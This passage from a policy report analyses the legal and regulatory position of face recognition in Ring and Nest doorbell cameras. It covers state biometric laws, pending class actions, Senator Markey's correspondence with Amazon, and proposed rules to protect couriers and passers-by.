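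| Colorado | Processing biometric data | The person it describes | Attorney general and district attorneys | Up to $20,000 per violation |
| Maryland | Processing biometric data that is not strictly necessary | Consent is not enough | Attorney general | Up to $10,000 per violation, more for repeats |
| Portland, Oregon | A private entity using face recognition in a place open to the public | Consent is not enough | Anyone the violation injures | $1,000 a day, or actual damages if higher |
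| Quebec | Using recorded biometric features to verify identity, or creating a biometric database | The person concerned, expressly | Privacy regulator; individuals can claim damages | Fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

How each law defines biometric data matters as much as its penalties. Illinois excludes photographs, but federal judges have allowed claims over face scans that software made from photographs. Washington's 2017 law excludes video recordings and the data generated from them, so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a faceprint computed from a doorbell clip. The state has never enforced that law, according to the EFF. Washington's 2023 law is broader because its definition mentions face images from which software could extract a template, so it might cover a clear clip that nobody has analysed.

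Maryland allows a company to process a person's biometric data only if this is strictly necessary for a product or service that the person has requested. A courier recorded by a home camera has made no such request, so the EFF concludes that the law essentially prohibits the companies it covers from processing bystanders' biometric data.

Quebec also requires a company to tell the province's privacy regulator about a biometric database at least 60 days before using it. In 2025 the regulator blocked the grocery chain Metro from introducing face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, because the system would have scanned customers who had not expressly agreed.

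Illinois law gives ordinary people the strongest incentive to sue. If 3 of the example doorbell's 8 daily callers were new, and software scanned all of them without written consent, about 1,100 people a year could each claim $1,000, for a total of $1.1 million. The total for a whole city would not rise in proportion to the number of doorbells, because Illinois changed its law in 2024 so that a person can recover only once when the same company repeatedly scans them by the same method. A courier scanned at 15 doors might have only one claim against Ring.

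### Where Ring and Google withhold the feature

Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois, Texas or Portland, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon Ring sued over facial recognition feature*. It offers the feature in most but not all of Canada, and Quebec is the most likely exception because of its law. *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026), a note by the law firm Baird Holm, cites a help page that excludes only Illinois from Google's face recognition.

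Ring's list does not include Washington, Colorado or Maryland, although all three have rules on biometric data. This may be because the risk of enforcement is greater in Illinois, which lets individuals sue for fixed sums, and in Texas, which has won very large settlements.

Baird Holm does not mention a Google exclusion in Texas, which is harder to explain because Google paid the state $1.375 billion in a settlement that included claims about Nest cameras. The settlement also covered location tracking and private browsing, according to PPC Land's *Google seeks approval for $68 million voice assistant privacy settlement*, so the sum is not a guide to what face recognition alone might cost.

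The EFF takes Ring's decision not to offer Familiar Faces in Illinois and Texas as a strong sign that the feature would not survive legal scrutiny there. That is a reasonable inference, but a company may also stay out of a state because losing a lawsuit would cost too much, even if it expects to win. Portland shows why an exclusion is not an admission that the feature is illegal. The city's ban covers places open to the public but not private residences, so it probably does not apply to an ordinary front door. Ring may have excluded the whole city because it also sells cameras to shops, or because checking each address was not worth the effort.

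These exclusions protect people according to where the camera is. An Illinois courier who delivers in Indiana can still have their face stored in a Ring library there. The courier would struggle to use Illinois law because it generally covers events that take place mainly in Illinois.

### Telling owners to get consent

Google tells owners to check their local privacy laws and, "if required", get the person's permission before saving face data. Ring gives similar advice. An owner can't get an unknown courier's permission in time, because the system has to measure the courier's face before the owner knows there is anyone to ask.

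Colorado's and Maryland's laws are aimed at businesses, and Texas's applies to commercial purposes. An owner using a doorbell at home may therefore find no local law that requires them to ask for consent, even if the company must. But Illinois's law covers individuals as well as companies, so an owner who got around Google's exclusion of the state could also have to ask.

The EFF argues that Amazon must itself obtain consent because it collects, processes and stores the data. It points to Colorado, where a company must obtain consent if it decides, alone or with others, why and how to process biometric data. Ring decides that its face recognition tool will save unknown faces and how long it will keep them. As in Europe, this makes it harder for Ring to argue that it only provides a tool which the owner switches on.

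The EFF counts at least 16 states that have recently passed general privacy laws, which often require consent for sensitive data. Most leave enforcement to state officials, so a courier can complain but cannot sue. The two groups of lawsuits now in federal court rely on older, broader laws to try to get around this restriction.

### What Sigwalt alleges against Amazon and Ring

Charles Sigwalt, who lives in Virginia, sued Amazon and Ring on 1 June 2026 in the federal court for the Western District of Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters. His lawyers, Lori Feldman and three colleagues, set out the allegations in *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com, Inc* (2026).

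Sigwalt alleges that he visited the homes of friends and relatives, that Ring collected his facial recognition data there without his knowledge, and that Ring still holds it. The original complaint gives no dates, addresses or camera models for these visits and does not explain how he knows that face recognition was on. No court has found that any of this happened.

The lawsuit proposes a nationwide class of everyone whose face data Familiar Faces collected, and a smaller class for Virginia. The complaint uses a figure of $5 million to show that the dispute is large enough for a federal court, and leaves the amount of damages to the jury. Biometric Update reports the figure as the minimum Sigwalt is seeking.

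Some of the complaint's supporting facts are weak. The complaint says Ring's storage limits appear to be untrue because a customer can cancel a subscription and later resume recognition with the old profiles. Ring's help page allows for this, but only until 180 days have passed without any recognition. The complaint also cites an Ada Lovelace Institute survey as evidence that Ring offends American ideas of privacy, but the respondents were in Britain.

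Sigwalt's lawyers estimate that each person's facial recognition data is worth between $20 and $134, based on what businesses save through lower running costs and less fraud. Those savings do not show that anyone would have paid Sigwalt, or the courier, that much for a faceprint.

Law360's *Sigwalt v. Amazon.com Inc et al* (2026) lists Kymberly Evanson as the judge. The case is now called *Ortega v. Amazon.com Inc.*, and the plaintiffs have filed an amended complaint, according to *Amazon.com Ring Camera Data Privacy Class Action*, a page by Hagens Berman, a law firm on the plaintiffs' side. The latest reported step is Amazon and Ring's request to dismiss the case, covered in Kimery's *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit* (22 September 2026). The companies argue that the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that broad state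 laws cannot create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise.

### The Google cases

Google faces several suits over Nest's familiar face detection. Levine (2026), in *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces*, lists three that Judge Edward Davila joined on 4 September 2026 as *In re Nest Privacy Litigation*, in the federal court for the Northern District of California:

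| Case | Filed |
|---|---|
| *Fennessy v. Google* | 29 June 2026 |
| *Trevino v. Google* | 1 July 2026 |
| *Miller v. Google* | 17 July 2026 |

Law360's *Google Faces Privacy Suit Over Nest Cam's Face Detection* covers a suit filed by Virginia residents, which is probably *Fennessy*. In *Miller*, a California resident alleges that Nest cameras captured and analysed her face as she walked through neighbourhoods and visited homes. She also alleges that Google stores unfamiliar faces whether or not they match anyone, does not disclose how long it keeps them, and has no way to exclude children. She wants to represent a nationwide class and a California class. No court has found Google liable for any of this.

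A fourth suit, *Morgan v. Google*, is not on Levine's list of three. It began on 9 July and makes eight claims, including intrusion and a breach of California's right of publicity, according to Baird Holm. Daily Journal's *Class action claims Google Nest cameras collect facial data without consent* (2026) describes a July suit, probably the same one, that relies on California and Virginia privacy law. Law360's *Google Sued Again Over Nest 'Harvesting' Passersby Data* reports that one of the later suits also alleges an intrusion that "goes beyond scanning faces". Nest's use of body size and clothing colour would be an obvious target for such a claim.

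The plaintiffs in the joined cases had until 19 October to file a single amended complaint, and Google's response was due on 1 December.

### Proving that a doorbell scanned a particular face

To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that creating a face template without consent can be such an injury. The Ring and Google cases are both in its territory. *Patel* should help the plaintiffs if they can show that the cameras scanned them, although that case rested on Illinois law.

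Amazon has a serious objection, which is that home face recognition is not yet widespread. Ring's Familiar Faces feature is off unless an owner turns it on, requires a paid plan, and works only at close range, so someone can visit many homes with Ring doorbells without being added to a face library.

The odds that a person has been scanned depend on how many owners use the feature, and the calculation is the same as for police requests to several owners. If the feature is on and gets a clear view at 10% of the homes a person visits, the chance that at least one has scanned them passes 50% at the seventh home. At 1%, it passes 50% at the 69th. A courier would reach either number within a day, but someone who visits a few relatives might not reach either in a year. Ring presumably knows how many customers have turned the feature on, but the plaintiffs do not.

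The plaintiff in *Miller* answers this kind of objection by alleging that she had no way to identify which devices scanned her. That is convincing for a passerby, who cannot see whether a doorbell uses face recognition, receives no notice, and has no account in which to look for her face. If a court required the exact camera and date at the start of a case, the people with the least information would find it hardest to sue, however often cameras scanned them.

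Sigwalt can find evidence more easily, so he has less excuse for leaving it out. He says he visited friends and family, so he could ask them to check the app for a profile of him. A named profile should still be there, but an unnamed one might be gone if Ring had not recognised him again for 30 days. Even then, the owner could confirm that the feature was on when he visited. The amended complaint may include such details.

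Other courts have been strict about vague claims. The law firm Duane Morris describes three recent suits over website tracking, including *In re Zeta Global* in New York, which the judge dismissed at the start because its allegations were too generic. The firm chose these cases as useful examples for defendants, so they do not show how often plaintiffs fail. A passer-by also cannot inspect a stranger's doorbell the way website users can often check which trackers a site sends to their browser.

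A judge could order a limited exchange of evidence before deciding on standing. The plaintiffs would list the addresses and dates they remember, and the company would state whether face recognition was on at each door. This would work for Ring, which runs the feature in its cloud. Google might have to ask the owners, since newer Nest cameras keep face data in memory that Google says nobody can access.

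Identifying everyone else in the class would be harder. Sigwalt's lawyers say Ring's records can identify the members, but some profiles are unnamed and others may have only a label such as "mail carrier." Searching the profiles with photographs of possible members would find more of them, but it would subject them to the face recognition they are suing over. In another of the cases Duane Morris describes, *Lewis v. Magnite*, a California judge refused to certify a class because questions about identification, consent and standing differed too much from person to person.

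### Whether general state laws cover faceprints

Amazon's second argument is about who should decide. Illinois lawmakers gave people a right to sue over face scans. Virginia's did not, and the original complaint relies on six other claims, each of which has an obvious weakness:

| Claim | What Sigwalt alleges | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia Consumer Protection Act | Ring secretly took biometric data for profit | Sigwalt was not buying anything from Ring when he visited |
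| Appropriation | Ring used people's pictures and likenesses for trade without written consent | The law protects a name, portrait or picture, not data in general |
| Virginia Computer Crimes Act | Ring examined identifying information without authority | Automatic matching may not count as reviewing information |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Ring invaded people's privacy in an offensive way | Virginia does not appear to recognise this claim |
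| Negligence | Ring failed in a duty not to collect the data | He must show a duty and real harm |
| Unjust enrichment | Ring profited from data it should have paid for | He must show a benefit that Ring ought to repay |

Amazon's argument is strongest against the first claim. Sigwalt's lawyers say Ring broke the consumer law partly by breaking Virginia's separate data protection act, which requires consent for sensitive data. But that act leaves enforcement to the attorney general and provides no basis for private suits, even under other laws. Its definition of biometric data also excludes video recordings "or data generated therefrom", so Ring could argue that the act does not cover a faceprint made from a doorbell clip.

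The intrusion claim has a similar problem. In *WJLA-TV v. Levin* (2002), Virginia's Supreme Court said that the state's lawmakers had adopted only one of the four traditional privacy claims, appropriation, and had implicitly left out the others, including intrusion. But Sigwalt also pleads the claim under other states' laws, many of which recognise it.

Sigwalt has a better chance with an appropriation claim. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), Virginia has two almost identical statutes against using someone's name, portrait or picture for advertising or "purposes of trade" without written consent, and courts are still working out how they apply. In a 2026 ruling on the data broker Acxiom, a federal judge read them narrowly. The plaintiff had complained about the sale of lists containing a great deal of personal data, but the judge found that the statutes covered only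 the names in them, and that selling a list of names was not a use for trade (Virginia Lawyers Weekly, 2026).

The judge noted that the plaintiff in that case had made no allegations about pictures. Ring stores pictures of faces alongside the faceprints, so Sigwalt can argue that his case is different. He still has to show that Ring used his picture for trade. Ring advertises the feature, but the complaint does not allege that Sigwalt's face appeared in an advert. An earlier class action against a face recognition company, *Roberson v. Clearview AI, Inc.*, also combined Virginia's civil appropriation statute with its Computer Crimes Act. It alleged that Clearview had obtained people's photographs without consent and used them for face recognition. That is closer to using a picture for trade than recording someone at a friend's door is.

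Amazon's argument should not win every time. Judges have long applied general privacy law to new technology, and a legislature that passes no biometric law has not necessarily decided to permit face scanning. The Google plaintiffs have a stronger case in California than Sigwalt has in Virginia, because California's courts recognise intrusion claims and people can enforce the state's constitutional right to privacy against companies. Google could still argue that a face shown on a public street is not private. The plaintiffs would reply that being seen by passers-by is different from having software keep a record of their faces.

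The original complaint against Amazon did not use Washington's 2023 act, although it seems the most suitable law. The act allows private suits, protects both Washington residents and people whose data a company collects in the state, and counts processing as collection. Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, might be able to rely on it if Amazon computed his faceprint in Washington, though he would still need to show an injury to business or property.

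### Earlier rulings on people who never used the service

Companies sometimes argue that they cannot be expected to get consent from people they have no relationship with. The Ninth Circuit considered this argument in *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024). Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but friends uploaded photographs of him, and Facebook's software computed a "face signature" from each one to check whether it matched a user's. Zellmer sued under the Illinois law.

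The trial judge thought it would be unreasonable to require Facebook to get consent from total strangers. The appeals judges rejected that reasoning and held that the Illinois law also protects non-users, which is the most useful part of the decision for couriers and neighbours.

Zellmer still lost because the judges held that the law covers only data capable of identifying a person. The evidence showed that Facebook's software could not use a non-user's face signature to identify anyone and deleted it almost immediately.

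If a doorbell company's software compares the courier's faceprint with the owner's profiles and then discards it, the company can cite *Zellmer* and say that it has done much the same as Facebook. The ruling helps the company much less if the software saves the courier as profile C and recognises C the next Tuesday. Ring and Google could still argue that an unnamed profile does not identify anyone, but the system singles out the same person on each visit, and the owner can add a name at any time.

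A court may also need a trial to decide whether data can identify someone. In June 2026, a California federal judge refused to end a claim under Illinois law over voice recordings because the two sides disputed this point, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

Canadian regulators have been stricter about brief processing. In 2020 three privacy commissioners investigated Cadillac Fairview, a company whose shopping-centre directories had cameras that analysed visitors' faces. The company said it had deleted the images soon after analysing them, but the commissioners found that it had collected biometric data without valid consent and that a contractor had kept numerical descriptions of the faces. A design that discards unmatched faceprints might therefore be acceptable under *Zellmer* but still require consent in Canada.

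In *Wise v. Ring* (2022), a federal judge in Seattle allowed Illinois residents to proceed with a claim under their state's law that Ring had collected their face geometry from its cameras' recordings. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true. The case came long before Familiar Faces, and Ring denied offering face recognition at the time. The decision also predates *Zellmer*, so a judge today would look more closely at whether the data could identify anyone.

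### What a ruling would settle

At this stage of the Ring case, the judge considers whether the allegations, if true, would support a legal claim, so a ruling now would decide less than headlines might suggest.

| Outcome | What it would settle | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal because the plaintiffs have not shown that Ring scanned them | These plaintiffs need better evidence | Whether the feature is lawful; someone with a screenshot of their own profile could try again |
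| Dismissal because general laws do not cover faceprints | These claims fail under the state laws the judge considered | Illinois law, Washington's 2023 act and enforcement by state officials |
| The claims go ahead | The plaintiffs have described a possible breach | Whether it happened, and whether they can represent a class |
| The plaintiffs win at trial | The company broke the laws at issue | Other states' laws, and whether owners share the blame |

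Neither trial court's decision would bind other courts. A Ninth Circuit decision on appeal would carry more weight, but the judges would still be predicting how another state's courts would read that state's law. None of these outcomes would stop an owner from filming the courier without face recognition.

The parties could also settle before any judge decides whether scanning strangers was lawful. Facebook's Illinois case over photo tagging ended that way, for $650 million, and so did the Texas cases against Meta and Google. Facebook also shut down the tool, as the EFF notes, so a settlement can change one company's product without setting a rule for others. If Ring agreed only to pay, each courier would have to show that they were owed money, and many would not know which cameras had scanned them.

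## Choosing between the rules proposed for home cameras

If Ring and Google settle their lawsuits, the courier may still have no clear right to refuse a faceprint. Legislators, campaigners and researchers have therefore proposed new rules for home cameras. This section first explains why companies have not already given couriers what they want, then compares the proposals.

### Why the market may leave the courier out

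When a household buys a doorbell camera, neither the buyer nor the company has to consider how the recording affects a courier who comes to the door, because the courier is not part of the sale. Liu and colleagues call this problem interdependent privacy: one person's decisions about data affect other people's privacy. It is an example of what economists call a negative externality, a harm to someone outside the transaction.

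Suppose face recognition is worth £20 a year to the owner of the example doorbell, and 300 strangers a year would each pay 10p to keep their faces out of it. The feature then costs the strangers £30 and benefits the owner by £20, but the owner turns it on because nobody can organise 300 payments of 10p. If only 100 strangers minded, the cost would be £10 and the benefit would exceed it. The owner would turn the feature on in both cases, so that choice does not show whether it does more good than harm.

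Competition can add to the pressure. Amazon told Senator Edward Markey that customers expect face recognition because it is already common in smart security cameras. A company that left it out might lose buyers, and the couriers who benefited would not make up for the lost sales. Companies do compete on privacy, but mainly on privacy for owners. In its October announcement, which Tsai quotes, Apple promises that "only users and the people they choose" can access their home data, a group that usually excludes couriers.

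Many camera owners are also recorded at other people's doors, so they may want protection too. A 2026 SafeHome.org survey, cited in CalMatters' *AB 2062* (2026), found that 61% of American households have a security camera and 48% have a video doorbell. But an owner who turns off face recognition is still exposed to the camera across the road. Every household on a street could prefer that nobody used the feature and still gain by turning on its own.

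### What neighbours gain and what they can settle

Cameras can also benefit people who did not buy them. A doorbell camera may film the person who breaks a window next door, giving the neighbour free evidence. If such benefits are large, a rule that discourages cameras could leave the street's residents worse off. Most of these benefits come from the video, though, and the neighbour can show the police the clip whether or not the software computed a faceprint. Limits on face recognition would therefore harm the neighbour less than limits on filming.

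Neighbours can also settle some disputes without a new law. They know who to ask, and they have reasons to stay on good terms. One might tilt a camera away from a garden, and the other might take in parcels in return. Pierce and colleagues designed Neighborly Settings to encourage such consideration and hoped it would shape new social norms. But their scenarios also included a neighbour who refused to turn a camera away.

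Private agreements are a reasonable answer for next-door neighbours, but not for most of the people the example doorbell records. A courier would have to negotiate with every household on the round, and each agreement would take more time than it was worth to either side. Passers-by usually have nobody to negotiate with.

### Markey's questions and Amazon's answers

Markey wrote to Amazon on 31 October 2025, before Familiar Faces launched, and asked the company to abandon it. Markey (2025) argued that letting owners choose whether to turn the feature on does nothing to protect the people it scans, who get neither notice nor a choice. He also noted that in 2019 Amazon had declined to say whether it planned to add face recognition to Ring.

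Amazon replied three weeks later:

| Markey's question | Amazon's answer |
|---|---|
| How will Ring get consent from everyone it scans? | Owners agree to follow the law, and an in-app message reminds them that it may require consent |
| How does Amazon notify people approaching a home? | It referred to the answer above |
| Can people other than the owner ask Amazon to delete their data? | They should contact the device's owner |
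| Has Amazon carried out privacy assessments or outside audits? | It described assessments by its own teams and mentioned no outside audit |

Amazon gave the third answer because, it said, owners are best placed to identify particular videos. That makes sense for recordings but less for faceprints, because Amazon's software can find a matching face faster than an owner can by scrolling through a video library.

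*Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries*, published by Senator Markey's office on 10 December 2025, identified delivery drivers, including Amazon's own, as the people whose privacy was most threatened. They might have to make deletion requests at "hundreds or thousands of homes", according to the findings quoted by SmarterArticles. Hundreds is plausible for a driver whose route keeps changing. At the earlier rate of 15 face libraries a day, a driver who never visited the same home twice would take 67 working days to reach 1,000.

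In a second letter on 11 February 2026, Markey (2026) again asked Amazon to end the feature. He says owners can keep face data indefinitely, which is true of named profiles, but he omits Ring's 30-day limit for unnamed ones. He also treats the reaction to Ring's Super Bowl advert as proof of "overwhelming opposition", but his evidence is mostly social media posts, which do not measure public opinion, and the advert was about finding dogs.

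The same week, Ring cancelled its partnership with Flock. Senator Markey called this "a good first step" in his office's *Markey Statement on End of Amazon Ring and Flock Partnership* and repeated his demand to end face recognition, but Amazon has kept the feature.

### Seven possible rules

| Rule | Who must act | Who benefits most | What the owner loses | How to check it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
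| Consent from everyone recognised | Company or owner | Anyone the software would scan | Most or all face recognition | Send a visitor who has not agreed | Nobody can ask a stranger in time |
| No faceprints of people who did not enrol | Company | Couriers and new callers | The list of unnamed faces | Send the same visitor twice | The software has to scan strangers to rule them out |
| Protective defaults | Manufacturer | Passers-by and neighbours | A few minutes changing settings | Set up a new camera | Owners can change them back |
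| Deletion across all cameras | Company | People who know to ask | Some named profiles | Ask several owners to look afterwards | It requires a search across households |
| Common indicators or labels | Manufacturer | People who see the light; buyers who read the label | A discreet camera | Inspect the product | Information does not give people a choice |
| Notice to neighbours under local rules | Owner | Neighbours | Time, and secrecy about the camera | Ask the neighbours | It misses couriers and passers-by |
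| Outside audits | Company and auditor | Everyone, indirectly | Nothing directly | Read the published report | A company can pass by keeping weak promises |

A consent rule could require the camera company, instead of the owner, to ask people for consent, but the company would be no better able to ask a courier before the camera scanned their face.

A strict consent rule may work much like a ban, judging by Ring's response to existing laws. Ring does not offer Familiar Faces in Illinois or Texas, and its help page now also excludes Quebec, according to SmarterArticles. All three require consent in some circumstances, and Ring has withheld the feature instead of finding a way to ask everyone.

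Even if a company found a way to ask for consent, couriers might not be free to refuse. Markey warned that Amazon was making its drivers "surrender their biometric data" by doing their jobs, according to Biometric Update's *Ring faces new scrutiny as lawmaker warns of biometric surveillance crisis*. Under a consent rule, an employer could add face recognition to the forms a new driver signs, so the law would also have to protect drivers who said no.

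A ban on faceprints of people who did not enrol could cover only storing them, or computing them as well. Banning both is almost the same as strict consent, because the camera could no longer compare a courier's face with those of the owner's friends. Banning only storage protects people less, but an owner with poor eyesight could still hear which friend was at the door.

### Why deletion everywhere needs a search

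A right to delete a face from every camera would spare the courier from asking at each door. But the company would first have to find every profile of the courier. According to Jungco, Amazon says it lacks the infrastructure to give police a list of all the cameras that have detected a particular person. A duty to delete a face everywhere could force Amazon to build that infrastructure.

The search would also produce false matches. If a company had 1 million libraries of 50 profiles each, it would compare the courier with 50 million profiles. At a false match rate of 1 in a million, about 50 profiles of other people would match by chance, and the company could delete them by mistake. Someone could also send in another person's photograph to have that person's profiles deleted.

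Using the time and address of a visit to find the profile to delete, as described earlier, would avoid the face search, but this would work only for people whose visits someone has recorded.

### Labels, lights and audits

The Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act, a federal bill, would require manufacturers to disclose a camera or microphone before sale, with exemptions for products such as phones and laptops, according to Congress Docket's *Informing Consumers about Smart Devices Act* (2025). Its weakness for home cameras is that it informs the buyer, who already knows that a doorbell camera has a camera. Senators Cruz, Cantwell and Curtis support the bill, and the title of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sens. Cruz, Cantwell, Curtis Reintroduce ‘Spy Fridge’ Act* suggests they had products like refrigerators in mind.

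Other bills apply similar ideas to different devices. A New York State Senate bill (2026) would require security features and warning labels on baby monitors. A California bill would ban people from disabling the recording light on wearable devices (LexisNexis, 2026). Legislators could extend that ban to doorbells, but a courier who saw the light would still not know whether the camera was using face recognition.

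Companies could also tell bystanders more in their privacy policies. Liu and colleagues list what European law requires these policies to include, such as storage periods and the rights of people whose data the company holds. They only recommend that policies acknowledge bystanders and give them a way to use their rights. Making both compulsory would be a modest change, although few passers-by would know which company's policy to read. Help Net Security's *Connected homes* summarises the study's ideas for the cameras themselves, such as scheduled quiet times.

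Outside audits could test what neither owners nor couriers can check, such as whether Ring deletes unnamed faces on time. Audits can also lead to changes, as in the 2021 civil rights audit of Ring's Neighbors app that Markey's 2025 letter cites. The Policing Project, which did the audit, announced that Ring had made "major changes" to its dealings with police as part of it. That audit predates Familiar Faces. A new one should publish false match rates for different groups of people, because Amazon keeps its own results private.

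### What lawmakers proposed in 2026

The bills differ most in whose permission they require.

| Bill | Main rule | Whose permission counts | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, Maldonado's bill | Consent before collecting face data | The person scanned | A House committee killed it in February |
| New York State, S9267 | Sharing and search features off by default | The owner | Passed the Senate on 2 June |
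| California, AB 2062 | Consent before third parties get footage | The customer and adult residents of rental homes | Passed the Assembly on 4 May |
| New York City, Intro 428 | No biometric systems that identify tenants or their guests in apartment buildings | Nobody's; it is a ban on landlords | Laid over in committee |
| Maryland, Conaway's bill | Police may run face recognition on home-camera images for certain crimes | None mentioned in the summary | House hearing scheduled for 24 February |

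The Virginia bill would have helped the courier most directly. Its sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, described a neighbour who rings a doorbell to borrow sugar and unknowingly has their face scanned. Kutner (2026) reported in *House committee nixes bill to limit biometric data collection without consent* that progressive groups supported the bill. A food retailers' association raised concerns, saying face data helped identify wrongdoing in shops. Each side of the vote included members of both parties. A bill limited to home cameras might have avoided the retailers' opposition.

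New York's bill would mainly give owners more control over companies. The New York State Senate's *Consumer Camera Privacy Act* (2026) would require companies to get an owner's separate consent before enabling "coordinated surveillance" features or using footage for training. This would affect Search Party, which is on by default, but would change little about Familiar Faces, which owners already have to turn on. Police who want footage from these features would need a warrant or the owner's consent, even in an emergency.

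State senator Rachel May sponsored the bill. Her office told Newsday that it was a response to the spread of searchable camera networks, not to the Super Bowl advert. Amazon did not comment. The last step listed in FastDemocracy's *Enacts the consumer camera privacy act* (2026) is the bill's delivery to the Assembly.

California's AB 2062 would require a company to get consent from the adults living in a rental home, as well as from its customer, before giving third parties footage from the home's cameras. That would help a tenant whose landlord controls the camera, but not a courier. The bill also excludes service providers from its definition of third parties, so a company could still hire another to process the video without that consent.

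The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2062* (2026), is sympathetic to the bill, and CalMatters' copy lists Oakland Privacy in support and no registered opposition. The bill received 73 votes in favour in the Assembly, according to FastDemocracy's *Security surveillance companies* (2026). The bill's author then cancelled a Senate committee hearing in June, so it appears to have stalled.

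Illinois lawmakers considered a similar limit on sharing. *Household Privacy-Consent* (ISACo, 2026) describes a bill that would add home security systems to the state's household privacy law. ISACo, the Illinois counties' association, took no position on the bill.

The two narrower bills in the table would have opposite effects. The ban in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 428* (2026) covers guests as well as tenants, but it applies to the building's owner, so it would probably not stop a tenant from using a doorbell with face recognition. The Maryland bill, described in Maryland General Assembly's *Law Enforcement* (2026), would make a clip of the courier more useful to police even if the doorbell never computed a faceprint.

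Congress could override some state rules with a privacy bill proposed by House Republicans. Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* reports that the US Chamber of Commerce and the technology group TechNet have called for a national standard. The Security Industry Association, a trade body, also wants one because its members sell across state lines and find differing consent rules expensive, according to its *Federal Privacy and AI Bills Are Gaining Traction* (2026). A rival bill from Representative Zoe Lofgren would preserve stronger state protections, according to Biometric Update's *House bill sets up new clash over federal privacy rules*. Whether state protections survive could matter more to a courier in Illinois than any new right in either bill.

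The Dutch data protection authority has asked manufacturers to ship cameras with privacy-friendly default settings, and Ring has begun introducing stronger default encryption. The encryption limits who can watch a clip of a courier, but it does not stop Ring's Familiar Faces feature from saving the courier's face.

### Three rules at the example doorbell

The example doorbell records up to 208 bystanders a day, made up of 200 passers-by and 8 callers. To compare three of the rules, assume that:

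- all 208 are different people, and the owner wants face recognition;
- the 8 callers and 22 of the passers-by show the camera a usable face;
- 3 of the callers are friends who have enrolled, while the courier and the other 4 have not;
- any movement starts a clip, the software looks for faces only in saved clips, and the library has room for new ones.

Without a new rule, the camera computes faceprints of 30 people a day, 27 of whom have not consented. The protective defaults in this example turn face recognition off and start recording only when someone enters the path. As calculated earlier, limiting recording this way leaves about one passer-by a day in the saved clips.

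| Rule | Kept out of saved clips | Spared an unwanted faceprint | Spared a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent from everyone, with the company responsible | 0 | 27 | 27 |
| No stored faceprints of people who did not enrol | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| Protective defaults, if the owner keeps them | 199 | 27 | 27 |
| Protective defaults, if the owner turns face recognition on | 199 | About 22 | About 22 |

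The figure of 27 depends mostly on how many pedestrians show their faces. It would range from 5 if none did to 205 if all 200 did. The last row also depends on owners keeping the motion setting. If one owner in five changed it back, defaults would keep an average of 159 people out of the clips at each door instead of 199.

Default settings help passers-by the most, but they don't help the courier here because this owner turns face recognition on. A storage ban would prevent a profile of the courier from being stored, but the camera would still measure their face every Tuesday. Combining the two would keep 199 people out of the clips and leave none of the 27 with a stored profile. The owner would keep alerts about enrolled friends and video of everyone at the door, but would lose the list of recurring strangers.

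A strict consent rule would also stop the camera from measuring the courier's face every week. But the owner would probably lose alerts about friends, unless the friends' phones could signal their consent before the camera scanned anyone. If the law let the company rely on the owner to ask for consent, and the owner asked only friends, all 27 people would still get an unwanted faceprint.
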